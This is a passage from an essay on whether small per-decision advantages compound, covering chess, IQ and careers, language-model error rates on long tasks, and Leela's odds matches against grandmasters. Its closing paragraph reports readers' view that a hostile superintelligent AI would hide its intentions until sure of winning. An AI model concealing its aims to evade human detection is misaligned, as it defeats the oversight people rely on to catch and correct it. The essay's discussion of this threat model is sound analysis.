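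Much of the disagreement is about a statistical correction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores hardly vary, and the correlation between score and job performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier work made this adjustment in many studies where employers had not used the test, or one like it, to choose the workers. According to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, published by SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, the work of Sackett and colleagues suggests that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests.

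*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that Sackett and colleagues were wrong to leave out the correction and ignored differences in job complexity. The second objection matters because Gottfredson reports correlations from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the job, so an average may hide strong effects in complex work. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still supports using the tests. Without any corrections, the recent studies show a correlation of 0.16. The true figure is probably higher because ratings measure performance unreliably, but it's unclear by how much.

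To compare these correlations with chess scores, we can convert them into the chance that the abler of two workers performs better. The table assumes that ability and performance both follow bell curves. Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average, which is not a modest gap, so the last column gives the chance for a gap of five points.

| Estimate | Correlation | Two workers picked at random | Five IQ points apart |
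|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% | 56% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% | 53% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% | 52% |

So even on the highest estimate, a modest gap in measured intelligence makes little difference to which of two workers does the better job. A performance rating usually covers months of work and hundreds of decisions, so most of the luck in single decisions should already have cancelled out. If the correlation is still only 0.2 or 0.3, then the ratings are poor or other lasting differences between workers matter a good deal, and probably both.

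### From a job to a career

The link is stronger over a whole career. Gottfredson, drawing on a reanalysis of ten large samples, gives correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between IQ and years of education, 0.4 to 0.5 for occupational status, and 0.2 to 0.4 for earnings. By the same conversion, if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher IQ ends up in the higher-status occupation 63 to 67% of the time. That happens to be close to the figure in the chess claim, but the average gap between two such people is 17 IQ points. For people five points apart, the figure is 54 or 55%.

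These figures only partly fit the averaging argument. The correlation with earnings rises with age, as it should if luck cancels over time. But it remains lower than the correlation with education, although earnings in middle age reflect many more decisions than schooling does. Much of the effect also seems to pass through education, since ability has a much smaller effect on occupation once researchers allow for years of schooling. A degree that someone earns at 22 can help them get jobs for the next 40 years, so part of the career effect comes from an early advantage that lasts. Gottfredson calls the way intelligence affects careers "ill-understood".

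Family background could also produce some of the correlation, if richer parents help their children get both better test scores and better jobs. Comparing siblings partly tests this. Siblings differ by 12 IQ points on average, and Gottfredson reports that these differences predict differences in adult success almost as large as those in the general population. That is decent evidence against family wealth as the main explanation, though siblings can also differ in health and character.

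### Does the benefit continue among the most able?

The argument about intelligence depends most on whether extra ability still helps at the top of the ability range. If it stopped helping above some level, a small lead over already capable people would bring little advantage.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish among the most able children, because they all score near the maximum. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for students several years older. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study includes more than 5,000 talented young people in five groups, and the researchers plan to follow them for 50 years. Four of the groups were selected through this kind of testing, and the fifth consists of graduate students in science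 and engineering.

*Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of this and similar research, reports that gifted students later earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population. It also finds no threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering, even within gifted groups. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* likewise lists belief in such a threshold among the persistent beliefs about ability tests that the evidence does not support.

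Eight times a small chance can still be a small chance. If 1% of people hold a patent and gifted people hold them at eight times that rate, 8% of gifted people would have one and 92 out of 100 would have none. More ability raises the average result, but any one person with more ability may still not achieve a particular outcome.

The main evidence that the benefit levels off comes from Sweden. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared wages with military test scores for 59,000 men. Ability and pay rose together up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, higher than roughly 84% of men. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested luck and social background as likely reasons, and noted that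 the research covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are, while the studies of gifted children measured how much able people achieve, so their findings need not conflict. Suppose men two standard deviations above the mean in ability were three times as likely to reach top pay as men one standard deviation above it. There are about four and a half times as many men at the lower level, so they would still outnumber the abler men among top earners. A modest average ability among top earners therefore doesn't show that extra ability stops improving a man's chance of reaching top pay, though it does suggest that ability has little to do with which well-paid men become the very best paid.

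Even that is uncertain. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the Swedish study, finds that the link between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or at the ability of high earners. The benefit of ability probably continues among the most able, though it is clearest for degrees and patents and disputed for pay.

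### Are the differences small to begin with?

Branwen's argument also requires that people differ only slightly in intelligence, so that something must amplify the differences. Branwen gives the example that people can repeat between three and seven digits in reverse order, a narrow range in absolute terms, yet end up with very different lives.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives reasons to think the range is wide. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. If people differ tenfold in what they can do, large differences in success can be explained without small advantages adding up. AI Impacts adds that nobody knows how much of these gaps comes from general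 ability and how much from training or other skills.

Small differences could produce large gaps in output if their effects multiply. If output is the product of eight factors, a researcher who is a third better on every factor produces about ten times as much (1.33⁸ ≈ 10), while one who is a third better on a single factor produces only a third more. Higher intelligence would therefore have to improve most of the factors to produce a large gap, and several of the likely factors, such as motivation, may have little to do with intelligence.

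### When every step has to succeed

The chances of passing each step multiply most strictly when one failure ends the whole attempt. Project 100,000, a US military programme of the 1960s, comes close to this. It admitted men whose test scores would normally have disqualified them, most with IQs of about 80 to 85, and compared their progress with that of a control group. To stay in, a man had to complete basic training and job training, then avoid discharge in each period that followed.

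The two groups passed each hurdle at similar rates. Among men who entered between 1966 and 1969, 94.6% of the low scorers completed basic training, compared with 97.5% of the controls. But Gottfredson calculated how many men passed every hurdle in turn, and found that after 18 months fewer than half of the low scorers were still in the service, compared with 72.8% of the controls. Five equal hurdles would give about these results if the low scorers passed each one 87% of the time and the controls 94%.

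The gap between the groups grew from 3 percentage points to more than 20, but at both stages the low scorers were roughly twice as likely as the controls to have failed. It widened because a steady difference in failure rates applied at more hurdles. This supports the idea that differences multiply across hurdles, but the difference in ability was large, so the example is weaker evidence about modest gaps.

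The mathematics is simple if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ, and the number of steps a person or machine can complete with probability *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | almost 0% |
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
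| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps because it halves the error rate. The same half-point gain from 90% adds less than half a step. As in the decisive-move model, the ratio between error rates matters much more than the difference between them.

A competitor who can complete tasks twice as long will still lose some contests. If two competitors with accuracies of 99% and 99.5% each continue until their first error, the more accurate one lasts longer only about two times in three. Halving the error rate also raises the chance of completing a task of fixed length by at most about 25 percentage points. For these two competitors, the gain is largest at 138 steps, where their chances are 25% and 50%. The gap is smaller on much shorter tasks, because both usually succeed, and on much longer ones, because both usually fail.

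### Language models on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. It cites research showing that the length of software tasks that leading AI models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. By the formula, that requires the error rate per step to halve every seven months. Accuracy per step would then rise from 98% to 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%, which looks like a slowdown even though the length of the tasks keeps doubling.

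To see how models behave in practice, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

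All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean getting each turn right about 95% of the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, though they had hardly differed on the first step. This supports the main point that small differences multiply, so a short test can miss differences that matter over a long task.

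Another test measured how many words the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate per step and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95%, a difference of 0.04 percentage points between two models whose limits differ by a factor of five. This conversion is rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another.

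### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on, partly because the models had to work with more and more text. To look for another cause, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record but still got worse after a faulty one.

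The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer fits the pattern. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the text helped the other models.

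Self-conditioning does not affect the chance of completing a task without any errors, since the first error has already ruined it. It matters in work that tolerates a few errors, because an early error makes later ones more likely, and luck then averages out less. A slightly more accurate model gains more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because it also goes longer before a first error makes others more likely.

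Most real work also lets people correct their mistakes, which the task in this study did not count. Someone who errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and so has an even chance of completing 693 steps rather than 69. Over a long task, the ability to notice mistakes can therefore matter more than making slightly fewer of them.

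## Which features of chess are missing from other contests?

Few other contests have all the features of chess that affect how a small edge adds up. A chess game contains many decisions, and players can't take back a move. Both players start with the same pieces and see the whole board, and no outside luck affects the result. They agree on what counts as winning, and one player's gain is the other's loss. An advantage gained on one move is still there on the next.

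The tally model gives a rough idea of how each feature works. With all seven features, a player with a 5% edge has an expected score of 62% over 40 turns. Each further row of the table removes only one feature. The sizes of the changes are invented, so the table can't show which feature matters most.

| Feature removed | Change to the model | Stronger player's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 turns, as before | 62% |
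| Many decisions | One turn | 52.5% |
| Equal resources | The weaker player starts four turns ahead | 38% |
| Full information | On half the turns, nobody can tell which move is better | 56% |
| No outside luck | Outside luck varies three times as much as the turns do | 54% |
| One agreed goal | The stronger player gives up one turn in 20 for another goal | 49% |
| Strict opposition | Both keep the turns they win, and nobody wins the game | 21 turns to 19 |
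| Gains that persist | Half the lead disappears before each new turn | 52.5% |

### One decision that outweighs the rest

Luck can't cancel out over a single turn. Having many turns helps the stronger player, but much less if one turn counts far more than the rest. Suppose one of the 40 turns counts as much as ten of the others. Whoever wins it gains a lead of ten, and the other 39 turns seldom reverse that lead because they typically shift the count by only about six. The stronger player's expected score is then 56% instead of 62%. Similarly, someone may make thousands of decisions at work, yet how their career turns out may depend mostly on which employer made the first offer.

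### Luck from outside the game

Suppose two shopkeepers compete over 40 decisions, and a road closure, an illness or a new tax also shifts the final count. The 40 turns by themselves have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. Let the outside luck have a standard deviation three times as large, about 19. The variances add up to 40 + 360 = 400, so the standard deviation of the total is 20. The better shopkeeper's lead still averages 2, and the expected score is

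P ≈ Φ(2 / 20) = Φ(0.1) = 54%

Bringing the score back to 62% would require an edge of about 16% per turn. A longer contest may also help, depending on how luck enters it.

| Outside luck | 40 turns | 400 turns | 4,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
| One shock of fixed size | 54% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Fresh luck on every turn | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| The same luck on every turn | 54% | 54% | 54% |

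A one-time shock matters less as the contest goes on, because the edge keeps adding up. With fresh luck on every turn, the contest has to last ten times as long to give the same result as before. Luck that favours the same side every time, such as a shop's position on a busy street or a lasting influence on a career, adds up as fast as the edge does.

### Playing without a queen

Chess players start with equal pieces, but in other contests one side can start ahead. A shop on a busy street, for example, has an advantage before either owner makes a decision. In the tally model, a player with a 5% edge gains an average of one turn on the opponent every 20 turns, so a player with that edge who starts four turns behind needs 80 turns on average to catch up.

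When two chess players are badly matched, the stronger one can give the other a head start by removing some of their own pieces before the game. This is called giving odds. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this custom to find out how much extra material a weak player needs against Stockfish 14. By titotal's estimate, the weak player was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million.

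| Stockfish plays without | Games | Result for titotal | Win rate | Range that luck allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | About 50 | One win, one draw | About 2% | Under 1% to 11% |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins | About 50% | 7% to 93% |
| A queen | 10 | Nine wins | About 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |

The last column gives a standard 95% range, which is wide for two extra bishops because there were only four games. The figure for an extra rook also slightly overstates titotal's chances, because titotal stopped playing after the first win. Still, an extra queen was clearly worth far more than an extra rook, and titotal lost all of the few games played with an extra knight.

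The rook helped less than its nominal value suggests, because a resource is worth much less when its owner can't use it yet. A rook starts in a corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so for the first part titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time titotal could use the rook, most of the advantage had gone.

With an extra queen against Stockfish, titotal tried to avoid disasters and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, titotal began with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make the count 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

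Gwern Branwen objected that Stockfish doesn't train for games it starts without a queen. It would never lose its queen in the opening by its own play, so these positions are far outside its experience, while the human can play more or less as usual. Branwen suggested having Stockfish play both sides and measuring how much extra computing time makes up for a missing piece. Other commenters objected that Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will answer well, when a player who is a queen down needs the opponent to answer badly.

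### An engine trained to start behind

The developers of Leela, the engine that learned chess by playing against itself, ran into the problem Branwen described. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that ordinary versions played much worse the more pieces they were missing. Without its bishops, the engine seemed to play as if they were still there. The developers therefore trained a separate network for games with missing pieces.

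The new training made a large difference. In March 2024, Leela lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games that it started without one of its knights, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* recounts. With the new training, it beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, at the same handicap, winning six games, drawing seven and losing one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the specialized network with the improvement. The two matches had different opponents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but later results also suggest that it helped.

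| Date | Opponent | Leela plays without | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | A knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | A knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Won 22–9 |
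| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs, says Nakamura had expected an extra rook to help him much more than an extra knight did (Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Xiong was the only player in the 2026 challenge to score more than half over a full set of games, despite a losing record on his first day. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average. It played for closed positions in which the opponent had no obvious way to use the extra material.

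The November event was the strictest test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at slow time limits, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it was playing at blitz speed and in up to a dozen games at once. Many of the opponents were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% for accuracy on the website Lichess's scale, which is less difficult than it sounds because a player who is far ahead can make small errors without losing much accuracy.

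Casual online games are weaker evidence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results at many handicaps, suggests that these games make the engine look stronger than it is. Once people are winning regularly, they move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay and try again. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual as a result. One commenter admitted to resigning early because Leela always accepts a rematch.

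Thinking time is also a resource. When Leela plays without a rook, its results correspond to a rating of about 2909 in blitz but 2321 at slow time limits, nearly 600 points lower, because people have roughly 25 times as long to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at slow limits, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and about 2600 if it started without a knight.

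Branwen's objection therefore holds. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman writes that players below FIDE Master, which requires a rating of 2300, generally can't win a blitz match against Leela even with an extra queen. Against Stockfish, a player rated 1100 won nine games out of ten with the same advantage. Some of that difference is due to the clock, but much of it must come from the training.

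Leela does the opposite of titotal and avoids even trades. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. The value of an extra piece also depends on the player's skill. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway.

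All these matches involve enormous gaps in skill, and the gaps in the 5% claim are much easier to offset. Regan and colleagues found that a lead of 150 rating points makes up for a deficit of 0.6 to 0.7 pawns. One extra pawn should therefore outweigh the claimed advantage, even at its upper end of 147 points. In a contest where the sides start with unequal resources, a modest edge in skill will often matter less than the difference in resources.

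Branwen expects a head start to be worth less in Go than in chess, because a longer game on a larger board gives the better player more time to recover by making slightly better moves. Branwen thinks the real world is more like Go in this respect. That seems right for long contests, such as two companies competing for decades. It is less convincing for a lawsuit or an election, which may end before the more capable side has overcome the head start.

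### Forecasting the weather a year ahead

A contest without full information can still favour the better player. In card games, guessing what the opponent holds is another skill. titotal lists secret information among the features of real conflicts that favour the more intelligent side, along with a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal. But even the more intelligent side can't find out some things in time.

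In the debate over titotal's experiment, one commenter argued that someone much smarter than both the commenter and a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather on a particular day next year any better than either of them. Another replied that the smarter person would presumably do a lot better at forecasting the weather two days ahead. The first agreed that intelligence can help at short range, but had in mind a contest with a single distant target and no credit for anything before it.

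A calculation shows why the advantage fades. If errors in a forecast double every two days, a forecaster who starts with half a rival's error can see two days further ahead, and one who starts with a thousandth of it can see 20 days further. A year contains about 182 doublings, so a useful forecast a year ahead would require a starting error roughly 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the acceptable final error. Long before then, both forecasters can do no better than quote the average for the season.

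The commenter also thought that chess rewards precision more than life does. In chess, putting a piece one square away from the right one can turn a win into a loss. In life, people can't carry out plans exactly, so they mostly rely on plans with a margin for error. Many slightly different plans would work about as well, so the best plan gains little over a decent one.

The main reply was that intelligence matters more when there are more options. Anyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and then even a perfect opponent can't beat them. Chess has far more positions and possible moves, so skill matters much more. Real life has vastly more options than chess. One commenter compared people's current ability at real life to that of a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules.

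A wider choice increases how much better the best option could be, but uncertainty limits how much of that improvement anyone can find. In the shopkeeper example, if a wider choice doubles the better owner's edge from 5% to 10% and outside luck stays as large as before, the owner's expected score over 40 turns is 58%. That is still below the 62% expected with the original edge and no outside luck. Tripling the edge would roughly offset the luck. Nobody has measured either effect for real life as a whole, so we can't tell from the size of the world alone whether intelligence matters more in real life than in chess.

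### Different goals and shared gains

The rules of chess define winning, but a different reward can still change what players try to do. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players could get a draw fairly easily because Leela often repeated moves when it was far behind. But draws did little to help them win the prize, so they had to take more risks.

Outside games, people often want different things. If we judge two lawyers by income, the abler one can lose a 5% edge by occasionally taking a poorly paid case because it seems important. In the table's example, two such choices in 40 are enough. The abler lawyer's decisions are no worse, but income doesn't measure everything that lawyer wanted to achieve.

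Chess players also know what the goal is, whereas in other contests it can be hard to find out. The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Strict opposition matters because it turns a small lead into a whole win. After 40 turns, the stronger player has won 21 on average and the weaker player 19. If each turn were worth £1 and there were no prize for finishing ahead, the stronger player would earn only about a tenth more. Most work is closer to this than to a chess game. Two bakers in different towns can both do well, even if one makes slightly better decisions.

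When two people aren't opponents, the weaker one can also learn from the stronger or join forces with them. A chess player gets no such help from the opponent during a game, though players can learn from stronger ones between games. After the engine AlphaZero appeared, human players began to push the pawns at the edges of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns.

The last feature is that gains persist. Without it, an edge could not accumulate. In chess, a captured piece stays off the board, although weak players often give their advantage back later. If a tenth of any lead disappeared before each new turn, perhaps because rivals copied whatever worked, the lead would stop growing once it averaged half a turn, because the tenth lost would then equal the 0.05 that the edge adds each turn. The stronger side's expected score would level off at about 59%, however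 long the contest lasted. If half the lead disappeared each time, the latest turn would outweigh all the earlier ones combined, and the expected score would be the same as for a single turn.

### What would "5% smarter" mean?

A per-move edge of 5% in chess is a share of the decisions in one game. Intelligence has no equivalent unit, although the claim about chess is often restated as one about someone who is 5% smarter.

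Even in chess, a 5% increase in rating has no consistent meaning. A player who goes from 1000 to 1050 has an expected score of 57% against someone at the old rating, while a player who goes from 2800 to 2940 has an expected score of 69%. Only differences in rating are meaningful, because the system uses them to predict results.

IQ scores can't be read as percentages either. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 105 means that someone did better than about 63% of people. In an online debate about the range of human ability, one participant calculated that a person who scores 160, four standard deviations above average, is 60% more intelligent than the average person. Others pointed out that the average and standard deviation are conventions. On a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 900 and appear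 80% more intelligent.

The choice of measure can change a comparison even within chess. Another participant gave approximate ratings of zero for a beginner, 1000 for a typical player and 2850 for Magnus Carlsen, which makes Carlsen's lead over the typical player a little less than twice the typical player's lead over the beginner. But the participant guessed that Carlsen is at least 100 times better than the typical player when judged by how quickly each can find a good new move in a well-known opening.

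The difficulty is greater with intelligence, because it covers many tasks that people can weight differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index of AI models based on benchmark results. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tie on it at 62 points when Fable runs below its maximum setting, and Fable leads at the maximum.

Astra does better than Fable on other tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable did at its maximum setting, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113. On a set of legal assignments, Astra passed more than twice as often. But thezvi reports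 that users' feedback on Astra has been mostly negative.

Which of the two models looks better, and by how much, depends on what one measures. Two chess players can find out which of them is better by playing each other enough times, but no single game can settle this for general intelligence. Anyone who applies the 5% claim to general intelligence must first specify which decisions are better, by how much, and for what purpose.

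### Is chess a guide to superhuman AI?

Yudkowsky uses chess to argue against the idea that everyone in the top tier of ability is about equally good. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman thinks he has already learned the important truths about chess. He reasons that a professional who has played three times as many games might be 10% better at a given tactic but couldn't be much better overall. A visiting International Master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay.

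Mr. Humman then proposes that they compete as a team, arguing that each must have strengths the other lacks. The visitor declines, saying that Mr. Humman surely knows many things he doesn't, but that in "the smaller universe of chess" one player can simply be better than another. This limits the comparison with chess, because a mind that was better at every chess position could still lack knowledge that others have about the rest of the world.

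Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, makes the comparison more directly, likening a fight between humanity and a much more intelligent AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster. He sees little point in discussing how the amateur might win, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replies that the same reasoning would show that an amateur given an extra queen can't beat Stockfish, which turned out to be false.

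Leela's results weaken the example but not the logic behind it. A player with an extra queen may lose to an engine that has trained for the situation, but with a large enough handicap even perfect play can't win, as when an engine has only its king left. The newer results do show that people are poor judges of how large that handicap must be, and even Nakamura misjudged it in his own game.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* made the same kind of error while arguing that chess shows the limits of superhuman skill. It estimated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it reliably. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, Leela without its queen performs at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit.

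The essay's other evidence is better. AlphaZero was far stronger than any human, but it still lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, experts could follow most of its moves, and it found no shortcut to victory. The essay concludes that engines win by doing what good players already do, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, more effectively and consistently.

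This is a fair argument against expecting a superhuman AI to work magic. But we also wouldn't expect magic from a player who wins by accumulating small advantages. If AlphaZero's superiority came mainly from ordinary moves that were slightly better, a player can overwhelm an opponent without doing anything incomprehensible.

Some readers of the essay replied that Go looks different, and that several games should be compared before drawing a conclusion. The best player can't beat a competent one at tic-tac-toe but usually can at chess, and Go leaves still more room for skill. If the trend continues, a domain richer than any board game would leave more room for superhuman skill. The trend rests on three games, but it weakens the case for treating chess as typical. Chess engines may be unusually close to the limit of skill in their game, since the vast majority of games between them end in draws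 (Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026)).

A stronger player doesn't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which White has many extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that these are draws, but Stockfish evaluates them as winning for White. Stockfish still beats every human because such positions are rare. A commenter explained that developers test changes by having versions of Stockfish play each other, and that fixes for this weakness haven't improved its play enough to justify the added complexity.

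A stronger side's rare weaknesses matter more when it starts with less. According to VnExpress, Joel Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long troubled engines. He won the match by a point, but he also had an extra knight, and without it this weakness would almost certainly not have been enough.

Much of the disagreement about AI, then, is about the starting position. titotal thinks that if people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have the world's armies on their side while the AI still depended on people for electricity and computers. Readers replied that a highly intelligent AI wouldn't reveal its intentions until it was sure of winning. Detecting it would be a contest of intelligence, which people could lose before they had used any of their resources. Chess provides no evidence about this, because both players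 always know when the game has begun.
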